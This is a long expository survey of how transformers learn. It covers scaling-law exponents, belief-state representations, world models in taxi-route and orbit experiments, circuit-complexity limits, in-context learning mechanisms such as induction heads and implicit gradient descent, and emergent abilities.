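In Pythia, a family of openly released language models, fits with a free exponent gave values from 0.31 to 0.37. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, tested which softmax produces this exponent. They trained a small Pythia model to copy the raw scores of a trained one, which bypasses the softmax at the output. The loss still had a tail with an exponent near 1/3, while scores inside the attention layers kept growing. Attention layers use a softmax to set how much weight each earlier token gets, so learning to concentrate on a few tokens may be the slow step. This corrects the group's earlier view that the output softmax was the bottleneck.

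If width and depth grow in proportion, the number of parameters N grows as the cube of the width, so the combined width and depth terms fall as N^(−1/3), close to Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34. The best use of a computing budget is then to increase parameters and data in equal proportion. The excess loss falls in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the budget, so halving it takes 64 times as much computing. On this view, engineers can improve the coefficients but not the exponents, at least with current designs. The coefficients also determine the best shape for a network. Liu and Gore calculate that the best ratio of width to depth for Hoffmann's models is about 64, but any ratio between 20 and 180 raises the excess loss by less than 5%.

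The evidence is weaker for the full formula than for the time exponent. Most of the fits fix the exponents and adjust only the coefficients. This shows that the formula is compatible with the data, but not that other exponents would fit worse. The Pythia models also cover too few widths and depths to test those terms well.

### A measurement that would decide

The two theories give different exponents. Liu and Gore suggest that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 apply to early training, before a model's predictions become peaked. Liu and colleagues object that the analysis of TinyStories and WikiText ignored the irreducible loss. Ignoring it can make an exponent of 1/3 look like 0.14, as in the example above.

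This objection affects the exponents more than the relation between them. If the excess loss L − E falls as D^(−b), the slope of the total loss L on logarithmic axes is b times (L − E)/L. Ignoring E shrinks the slope against context length by the same factor, if both slopes are measured at the same loss. The match between γ/(2β) and the trained models could therefore be genuine even if the true exponent on TinyStories is larger than 0.185.

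Even after correcting for E, the formula may still give a data exponent below 1/3. Lufkin and colleagues measured differences between losses, in which E cancels, and found exponents no larger than 0.38. If β were near 0.9, as in TinyStories and WikiText, the formula would turn these values into data exponents of only 0.15 to 0.21. To give 1/3, it would need a β of about 0.4 to 0.6, and nobody has reported β for the books and papers in their study.

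The most direct test would be to measure γ and β on several kinds of text for which γ/(2β) differs widely, then train the same network on each. Each run should go through its text only once and continue until the predictions are peaked, and the fit should leave both E and the exponent free. If the exponents follow γ/(2β), the statistics of the text set them. If they are all near 1/3 and only the coefficients differ, Liu and Gore are right. Code would be a useful test because its entropy doesn't follow a single power law. The horizon theory therefore predicts that the loss on code bends on logarithmic axes, while the softmax theory predicts that it approaches a straight line with a slope of −1/3.

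The theories also disagree about whether models run short of distinct text or of training steps. Liu and Gore expect that, once a dataset is large and varied enough, repeating it could lower the loss much as new text would. Xu and colleagues found that models still did better with more distinct text even when they could repeat their text as often as was useful, so data were a limit at 100 to 400 million tokens. Varying the amount of distinct text and the number of training steps separately on much larger datasets would show whether that limit goes away.

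## What does a transformer learn by predicting the next token?

Large language models are transformers, a kind of network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Developers first train them to predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A network that does this well may have learned something about whatever produced the text. Researchers test this by training networks on artificial data whose source they know exactly. Some of these networks represent the source faithfully, while others predict almost perfectly without doing so.

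### The attention step

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, adds information about its position, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a small network with one hidden layer processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the list at each position. Researchers call these lists the residual stream.

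Attention multiplies each token's list by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The token at position t then receives

output = Σ aₛvₛ, with aₛ proportional to exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d),

where the sum covers position t and all earlier positions s, the weights aₛ add up to 1, and d is the number of entries in each key. For example, suppose the text is "The river bank", d is 2, and the query for "bank" is (2, 1):

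| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| river | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 8.34 | 0.73 | (0, 1) |
| bank | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.18 | (1, 1) |

The output is 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.73 × (0, 1) + 0.18 × (1, 1) = (0.27, 0.91). Most of it comes from "river", which later layers can use to determine what kind of bank this is.

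Each layer runs several of these attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. After the last layer, another matrix turns the list at each position into a score for every possible next token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Since no position receives information from later ones, a single pass gives a next-token prediction at every position of a training text.

### Why good prediction needs inference

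The probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. A model that gets every next-token probability right therefore gets the probability of every text right. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the loss on a text is the sum of its next-token losses.

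Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, a fair one or one that lands heads 90% of the time, and flips it repeatedly. Bayes' rule gives:

| Flips so far | Chance that the coin is biased | Chance that the next flip is heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Heads | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Heads, heads | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Heads, tails | 0.26 | 0.61 |

After one head, for instance, the probability that the coin is biased is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25) = 0.64, and the probability of another head is 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.76. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities, so an ideal predictor's output must track the probability that the coin is biased, even though the training data don't label which coin was used.

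The hidden cause can also change as the sequence goes on. In a hidden Markov process, a system moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. Let η be the list of probabilities that an ideal observer gives to the states, and let T(x) be the matrix whose entries are the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one state to another. After seeing x, the new belief is

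η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x)).

An observer's belief about the current state of a process can contain more than the next-token probabilities. For example, suppose a process repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the next bit is the random one. An observer who sees 10 can't tell whether the next bit is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both should give 0 a 50% probability, but if the next bit is 0, the first observer should then expect another 0, while the second should expect a 1.

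A transformer could in principle avoid storing such beliefs, because it can look back at the earlier tokens whenever it needs to. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether it stores these beliefs.

### Beliefs inside the network

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states and three letters. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. For this process, the points that can occur under the update formula form a fractal. The team fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the network's final residual stream to the triangle, and the same fractal appeared, including for inputs left out of the fit. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point.

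In another process, two random bits are followed by a bit that shows whether they differ. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about the state of this process, many of which give the same next-bit probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between these beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-bit probabilities (R² = 0.31). Finding this match required combining the residual streams of all the layers. Rick Goldstein has since built a network by hand that predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so good prediction doesn't require the linear geometry that training tends to find.

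The update formula processes tokens one at a time, whereas attention handles all earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention in a one-layer transformer approximates the belief by adding up a separate correction for each earlier token. With the two coins, one head raises the chance of the biased coin by 0.14. Adding this twice gives 0.79 after two heads, close to the correct 0.76, but after five heads the sum is 1.21, which is too large to be a probability. In the trained transformer, the numbers after the attention step formed a different fractal from the true beliefs, as the theory of separate corrections predicted. The small network that follows attention then turned that fractal into the correct one.

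A world with many parts has too many joint states to track. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into a single stream of 432 possible tokens, without marking which part of a token came from which process. A joint belief about all five processes needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need 5 × 2 = 10. The trained transformer used about 11. The team then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes the five beliefs depend on one another, so storing them separately loses information. Networks still reduced their representations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was strong, they later expanded them. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports separate beliefs about two processes that influence each other.

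These networks were tiny and were trained only on data from the artificial process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly released language models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them newly invented. Linear maps recovered the beliefs from the models' internal numbers with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers replaced the part of those numbers that encoded the belief, the models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief.

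The evidence is weaker than it appears from those R² values. The team chose processes that the models predicted well, and for most processes the belief was also fairly easy to read from sequences in which each letter depended on at most the previous one. The model they studied most closely typically predicted only about as well as a rule that uses the last four or so letters. It is also unclear whether the models use the parts of a belief that don't affect the next letter.

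### Grammars, and what networks learn first

In 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li studied longer-range structure by training GPT-style models on sentences generated from artificial context-free grammars. Like the random hierarchy model, such a grammar builds each sentence from layers of rules, and only the lowest level is visible. The sentences were hundreds of letters long, and the same short string could come from several hidden symbols, so working out a sentence's structure required comparing many combinations. The standard method is dynamic programming, which finds the possible structures of short stretches and reuses those results for longer ones.

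The models learned to continue sentences grammatically. Allen-Zhu and Li could also use linear probes to recover the hidden symbols and phrase boundaries from the models' activations, although the training data contained only the letters. Attention linked the ends of related phrases in a pattern resembling the information flow in dynamic programming. Models that encoded the distance between tokens did better than those that encoded only absolute positions. These grammars differ from English, however, in that every string clearly either obeys the rules or breaks them.

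Networks tend to learn short dependencies first. Nora Belrose and colleagues found in 2024 that language models match the frequencies of single tokens early in training and then those of adjacent pairs. Jérôme Garnier-Brun and colleagues tested this the same year on artificial data with a tree structure, where they could remove all correlations beyond a chosen distance. Their transformers learned correlations at longer distances as training went on, one level of the tree at a time. Increasing the amount of data has a similar effect, since it also lets a model use words further back.

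### A taxi model with an impossible map

A transformer can predict well and still have a poor model of what produced its data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, each starting with the origin and destination of a taxi ride. One model learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. Nearly 100% of the next turns they predicted were legal, and 97% of the shortest-route model's routes were the shortest possible.

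The team counted a model as having recovered the street map if it allows exactly the legal routes. They proved that this happens if and only if the model allows exactly the legal turns at every point. Getting the turns nearly right guarantees much less. In their example of a game, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

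Their tests therefore use sequences of several moves. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The distinction test uses routes that end in different situations and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Each test gives a score from 0 to 1.

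| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the rate the model made them. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

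Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and found an accurate map after all. They could read the taxi's position reliably at 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the encoded position to a place next to the destination. The model chose the correct final move in 93% of 200 trials with the edit and in none without it. The model also encoded the direction of the destination and used it to choose between legal turns.

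The errors arose when the model lost track of its position on this map. The model represents about 4,500 intersections in roughly 244 dimensions, so their representations overlap. Long rides that were still far from the destination hardly ever occurred in training. On these rides, the signal for the current position weakened and the model sometimes acted as if it were elsewhere. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. A bad map drawn from a model's outputs therefore doesn't prove that its internal map is bad. Random errors were also a poor comparison, because the model's errors were concentrated on unusual rides.

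This defence doesn't apply to the shortest-route model. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could read its position reliably at only 12.7% of intersections. The information is present, since the original team's trained probe had recovered the position in 91% of examples. But the map is much less usable than that of the model trained on random walks, probably because efficient routes seldom show what lies beyond a wrong turn. In a smaller random-walk model, legal turns and the direction of the destination emerged before precise positions did.

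### Orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer learns the shape of the orbits or the force behind them. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planet positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

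An inductive bias probe then tested what the orbit model would carry over to a new task. The probe trains a model further on many small, invented datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state of the system, here the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. A model that has learned to use that state should give similar answers for inputs with similar states. But the orbit model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

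The team also trained the model to output the gravitational force, then searched for a formula that described its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true state as input.

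The force test has a weakness. The formula includes the planet's mass, which is difficult to infer from the positions because a light planet's orbit barely depends on it. This can't explain why the model also got the distance wrong.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the tokens. The original team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, its representations of the bins reflected their true positions only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the earlier positions in training, so that the network learned to correct its own errors. They then varied how many earlier positions it could see:

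| Positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given 100 positions of a planet, the network in effect fits an ellipse and continues it. Given only two, it has to compute the planet's acceleration. The ellipse-fitting network predicted better because averaging over many points reduces the effect of noise. The network with the lower loss had therefore learned Kepler's description of the orbit rather than Newton's. For a planet circling a single sun, the ellipse is a correct model of the data, but it doesn't extend to questions about forces.

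Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. After further training to output the whole board, an Othello model often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. The taxi model gave similar representations to intersections with the same legal turns, which made many of its errors harmless. In these cases, next-token training taught the models the distinctions that mattered for the next token more reliably than finer ones.

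### What a fixed number of layers can't compute

Some computations are beyond a transformer no matter how long it trains. Suppose a magician repeatedly swaps two of five cups, and the task is to say where every cup ends up. Someone watching only has to update the arrangement after each swap, but a transformer that must answer immediately has to combine all the swaps, however many there are, in a fixed number of layers.

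William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided its numbers have a precision of order log n bits for an input of n tokens. These circuits have a fixed number of layers of gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are on, and their size grows only as a power of the input length. Most complexity theorists believe that such circuits can't track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps (the conjecture is that the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ). If they are right, no transformer of this kind can do it in one pass.

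The limit applies to inputs of unlimited length. Two successive swaps make one rearrangement, so repeatedly combining neighbours in pairs reduces 1,024 swaps to a single rearrangement in ten rounds. Bingbin Liu and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to show that the number of layers needs to grow only as the logarithm of the number of steps, so a network with a few dozen layers could in principle follow a very long sequence.

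Writing down intermediate steps removes the limit. If the model outputs the arrangement after each swap, it makes another pass through the network for each new token, and can read the previous arrangement and update it. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the gain depends on how many steps the model can write. Having log n steps adds little, but a number proportional to n is enough for the cups and any other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory. With a number of steps polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These constructions use an idealised form of attention, which averages equally over the highest-scoring tokens, and a slightly modified normalisation step.

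They also prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Written steps can help with training too. In the parity problem with ten unknown inputs, for example, the training data can show the running product after each input. Every step then depends on only two numbers, so the network gets a useful signal that the final answers alone don't provide. Noam Wies and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2022.

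### From low loss to reasoning

None of this lets us use a language model's loss on text to calculate how well it will reason. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token, and a better model raises the probability of the correct token from 0.1 to 0.9. The average loss falls by (ln 9)/1,000, or about 0.002. That is less than a twentieth of the improvement that the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 got from better training settings. A model can achieve the same reduction by predicting common phrases slightly better, without reasoning any better.

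The theory of beliefs can't yet make the connection either, because it predicts a network's internal geometry from the hidden states of the process that produced the data, and nobody can list those states for English. Current reasoning models are a further complication, since developers train them beyond next-token prediction, often by rewarding correct answers, and let them write long series of intermediate steps. Simon and colleagues write that large language models have arguably made deep learning more mysterious than it was a decade or two ago. The results on circuits show which computations a transformer's design allows, and scaling laws predict its average loss, but no theorem gives the loss at which a model trained on text can carry out a proof.

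## How can a trained transformer learn a new task from its prompt?

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), by Xie, Liang and colleagues, describes a GPT-3 prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Its parameters don't change while it processes the prompt, so it has to infer from two examples that the task is to name a nationality. Researchers call this in-context learning. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI made it widely known in 2020, when they reported that GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and add small numbers this way.

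This ability was surprising because the model is trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text. Earlier networks that could learn new tasks from examples had been trained specifically to do so. Ordinary text also rarely resembles a prompt that lists examples of a task. For instance, a biography that says Einstein was German usually goes on to discuss his physics rather than Gandhi's nationality.

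### Recognising a task from training

Xie and colleagues suggest that the examples are evidence about which kind of text the prompt comes from. In their mathematical model, each training document has a hidden "concept" θ, such as the usual format of a short biography. A hidden Markov process whose transition probabilities depend on θ then generates the document. A prompt consists of n examples from one concept, θ*, with a delimiter such as a line break between them. The ideal predictor averages over the concepts:

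p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | θ, prompt) × p(θ | prompt).

Suppose each example raises the log odds of θ* over a rival concept by 2 on average, and each unnatural join between examples could lower them by at most 0.5. The net gain is then at least 1.5 per example on average, so four examples multiply the odds by about e⁶, or 400.

The theorem covers the case where, for every rival concept, the evidence in an example exceeds the largest possible error from the joins. As the number of examples grows, the predictor's error rate then falls to the lowest possible for θ*. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join. The proof assumes that

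- the network has learned the distribution of its training text exactly,
- θ* is one of the concepts in that text,
- no delimiter strongly favours a wrong concept,
- examples begin much as text after a delimiter normally would, and
- under θ*, any hidden state can follow any other and any token can occur.

Choosing among known tasks takes little evidence. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a later result that bounds the error by (ln N)/τ, where N is the number of possible sources in the mixture and τ is the context length. Increasing N from a thousand to a million only doubles this bound.

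Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, but in-context learning failed if the training text had only one concept or if the prompt used a new one. LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention, reached 95.8% accuracy in one setting where the largest transformer reached 84.7%, so recognising a known task doesn't require a transformer.

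### Running a learning algorithm

In 2022, Shivam Garg and colleagues trained transformers on sequences x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, with a new random function f for each sequence. The transformers learned to predict f at new inputs when f was linear, and even when it was a small neural network. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ekin Akyürek and colleagues found that transformers trained on linear regression can imitate standard methods, including gradient descent and ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients).

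Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how a single attention layer can take a gradient step. They used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and weights each value by its key times the query. Take the model f(x) = wx, start at w = 0, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. One step of size η gives w = ηΣyᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a query x is

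Σ (ηyᵢ)(xᵢx).

This is exactly linear attention with keys xᵢ, values ηyᵢ and query x. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the slope of the loss at zero is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. A step of size 0.2 takes w to 2, and the prediction for a query of 3 is 6. Attention gives the same result:

| Example | Key | Value | Key × query | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | 0.8 | 6 | 4.8 |
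| Total | | | | 6 |

The layer can also subtract from each example's answer the part that the step has explained. The next layer then takes another step on what is left.

This method has a fixed step size, which doesn't suit every prompt. For the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), the same step takes w to 4, so the prediction is 12 instead of 6. Von Oswald and colleagues found the same weakness in a linear-attention layer trained on random regression problems. On inputs larger than those in training, its error grew just as a gradient step's did. After a simple rescaling, the layer's weights matched the construction's so well that averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for normally distributed inputs, a single layer of this kind can't do better than one gradient step.

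Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for the curvature of the loss. The match to gradient descent was weaker with ordinary softmax attention.

Unlike a normal prompt, these experiments put each input and its answer in the same token. When the inputs and answers were separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two. Its first layer apparently learned to combine each input with its answer.

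### Induction heads

A similar copying step is part of a circuit that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied at Anthropic. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", the circuit makes "Dursley" more likely to come next. On the sequence ABCAB, it works like this:

1. In the first layer, an attention head at each position looks at the previous token and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. The position of C now also records that B came before it.
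2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final B searches for positions that record a preceding B, and finds C.
3. The induction head copies C's identity to the output, which raises the score of C as the next token.

The circuit needs at least two layers, because a key in the first layer contains no information about the preceding token. It works for any pair of tokens, even ones that never occurred together in training.

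Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in models with more than one layer. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models formed no induction heads and improved little at in-context learning. When the researchers let each key include part of the previous token's key, one-layer models also learned in context, and deeper models began to do so earlier in training than they had without the change.

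The strongest evidence comes from small models with only attention layers, where removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning. The team ran no such experiments on large models, and for some of them had only about 15 snapshots of training. Some other change, such as learning to combine layers, could have produced both the induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism is more complex in larger models, although they still retrieve tokens by matching repeated sequences.

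### How gradient descent builds the circuit

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proved that training can produce an induction head. In one version of the paper's task, every sequence comes from a new Markov chain, in which each token depends only on the one before. A good strategy is to find all earlier occurrences of the current token and count which tokens came next. If B was followed by C three times and by A once, the predicted probability of C after B is 75%.

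In the proof, the gradient increases attention to the earlier position that is most informative about the current token. In a Markov chain this is the previous position, because information fades with distance. For example, if each letter in a chain with two possible letters has a 90% chance of repeating the one before it, it matches the letter two places back 82% of the time and the letter three places back 76% of the time. The first layer therefore learns to attend to the previous position. Training the second layer then strengthens the matching step. The loss provably approaches its minimum as sequences get longer, and the circuit also works on new kinds of chain if no transition is too rare.

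Nichani and colleagues simplified training considerably. They trained only two matrices, one after the other, used exact averages over all possible sequences, and fixed the other connections in a pattern they had seen in trained networks.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained both layers together in a model with eight parameters, plus weights for relative position. Two quantities control the result: δ, the first layer's preference for the previous token, and β, the strength of the matching in the second layer. Neither helps much alone, so the network spends a long time predicting from overall token frequencies. During this plateau,

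dβ/dt ≈ IH/(3N) and dδ/dt ≈ F/(3N),

where N is the sequence length, H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N is roughly ln N, and I and F are positive constants that depend on the chains. They are positive because of slight biases in the data. For instance, a random chain is a little more likely than average to return to the state it has just left. Once β and δ are large enough, attention sharpens and the loss drops suddenly.

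For sequences of N tokens, the length of the plateau should be proportional to N/ln N, so sequences of 1,024 tokens should need a little over three times as many steps as sequences of 256. Experiments confirmed this scaling in the small model and in a more standard two-layer transformer. The result does not cover more sophisticated optimisers or other ways of encoding position.

### How varied must the training tasks be?

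In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues used sequences of handwritten characters and their labels to study which properties of the training data lead to in-context learning. It appeared when examples of a class came in bursts and when there were many rare classes. Both make the prompt more useful than memorised labels. Text has the same properties, since an unusual name may occur many times in one document and almost nowhere else. In 2023, Gautam Reddy reproduced these effects in a smaller network and traced the ability to an induction head that formed suddenly.

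In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on fixed sets of eight-coefficient linear regression tasks, varying the number of tasks in the set. They compared the transformers with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor averages over the training tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the prompt. The generalising predictor uses ridge regression.

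Suppose the only training tasks are y = x and y = 2x, and the prompt contains (1, 5) and (2, 10) with a query of 3. The memorising predictor uses y = 2x and predicts 6. Ridge regression, with the noise variance of 0.25 from the experiments, predicts 14.3, close to the correct 15.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, further training on the same tasks brought the network closer to ridge regression rather than further from it, although memorising would have given a lower training loss. The threshold roughly doubled when the number of coefficients doubled, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of coefficients.

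Raventós and colleagues call this non-Bayesian because the network doesn't treat the training tasks as the only possible ones. But ridge regression is also Bayesian inference, with a prior that covers every possible set of coefficients. The experiment therefore rules out only Bayesian inference with a prior limited to the training tasks. A solvable model by Yue Lu and colleagues also switches from memorising to generalising as tasks become more varied. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) cites it as an exact theory of linear attention.

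### Why the ability can fade

In 2023, Aaditya Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning can disappear with further training, even while the training loss keeps falling. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. After N training steps, they set the log odds of memorising over generalising to

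γN^(1−α) ΔL − C.

ΔL is how much lower the loss on the training tasks is when the model memorises than when it generalises, C is the penalty for the extra complexity of memorising, and α and γ are constants. The model generalises early in training because that solution is simpler, then switches to memorising when N reaches (C/γΔL)^(1/(1−α)). If α is 0.5, doubling C makes the switch take four times as long. Adding tasks raises C and eventually shrinks ΔL, so the model keeps generalising for longer.

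With three fitted constants, this formula reproduced the networks' predictions for linear regression with an average R² of 0.97. But the constants come from trained networks, so we can't use the formula to work out in advance when the ability will fade.

Wurgaft and colleagues also found that networks trained on very many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorising them. The threshold in the regression experiments could therefore just be the point where this drift takes longer than the training run. There is some evidence against this, because Raventós and colleagues had trained a smaller model for four times as long and the threshold did not move.

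Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in a two-layer transformer trained on Markov chains with ten states:

| Number of training chains | What the network learns |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | It memorises the chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It forms an induction head, then memorises the chains |
| Above about 7,000 | It keeps the induction head |

The lower threshold depends on which circuit develops first. Slowing the induction head's development doubled this threshold, and speeding up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was seeing raised it tenfold. The upper threshold probably reflects how many chains the network can store. Its value is extrapolated, because memorisation near this threshold takes too long to observe.

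### What do large language models do?

In small networks, the right explanation depends on the network's design and its training tasks. When there are few training tasks, Bayesian inference over those tasks describes the predictions well. When there are many regression tasks, linear-attention layers take gradient steps, while ordinary transformers make predictions like those of ridge regression, though it is less certain how they compute them. Networks trained on many Markov chains use induction heads. Large language models are harder to classify because nobody can list the tasks in their training text.

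There is little evidence that large language models run gradient descent on the prompt. Damai Dai and colleagues reported in 2022 that examples in a prompt changed GPT models in ways that resembled fine-tuning on those examples. But Lingfeng Shen and colleagues found in 2023 that prompting with examples and fine-tuning on them changed the outputs of Meta's LLaMA-7B differently. The order of the examples also strongly affects GPT-3's accuracy, but it would not affect the result of a single gradient step on all of them.

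*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes a 2025 result that a transformer implicitly adjusts its weights to the context. The basic algebra is short. If the context changes the input of a weight matrix W from a to a + d, then

W(a + d) = (W + Wdaᵀ/|a|²)a,

so the context has the same effect as a change to W. This holds for any change d, helpful or not, and therefore doesn't show that the model is learning.

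Experiments with wrong labels give better evidence. Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the answers in a prompt's examples with random ones barely lowered the accuracy of 12 language models. This suggests that the examples mainly helped the models recognise a familiar task, as in Xie's theory. But when Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in 2023, so that positive reviews were labelled negative, large models often followed the reversed labels while small ones did not. So large models can also learn a new rule from the examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models by treating the prompt as evidence about hidden concepts.

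Eric Todd and colleagues found a possible mechanism in 2023. A few attention heads carry a compact "function vector" that represents the task, such as giving a word's opposite. Adding this vector to the model's internal numbers can make the model do the task without examples. Gibson and colleagues found something similar in their memorising networks. When they moved the task vector from one sequence to another, the network used the first sequence's chain to make its predictions.

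In a comparison by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt, reported in *When Context Sticks* (2026), larger language models relied mainly on function-vector heads to learn from a few examples. Induction heads may be a precursor to these heads during training. Their finding is compatible with the Anthropic results, because Olsson and colleagues measured the loss on later tokens, which falls whenever a model copies a repeated name or phrase. Induction heads best explain that kind of copying, while function vectors best explain how a model recognises a task from a few examples. It is still unclear how large models learn a rule that their training text didn't contain.

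## Why do some abilities appear suddenly, and can they be predicted?

A language model's average loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters and data, but its score on a particular test can stay near zero through several model sizes and then rise sharply. A single network can also improve suddenly during training, long after it has fitted its training data. These jumps need separate explanations because the first appears across separately trained networks, while the second happens within one network.

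### Jumps between model sizes

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, such as three-digit addition, until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

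A model's failure at a task does not reliably predict whether a larger model will fail too. GPT-3 could not reliably identify whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, a larger model with 540 billion parameters and the same basic design, later scored above chance on this test.

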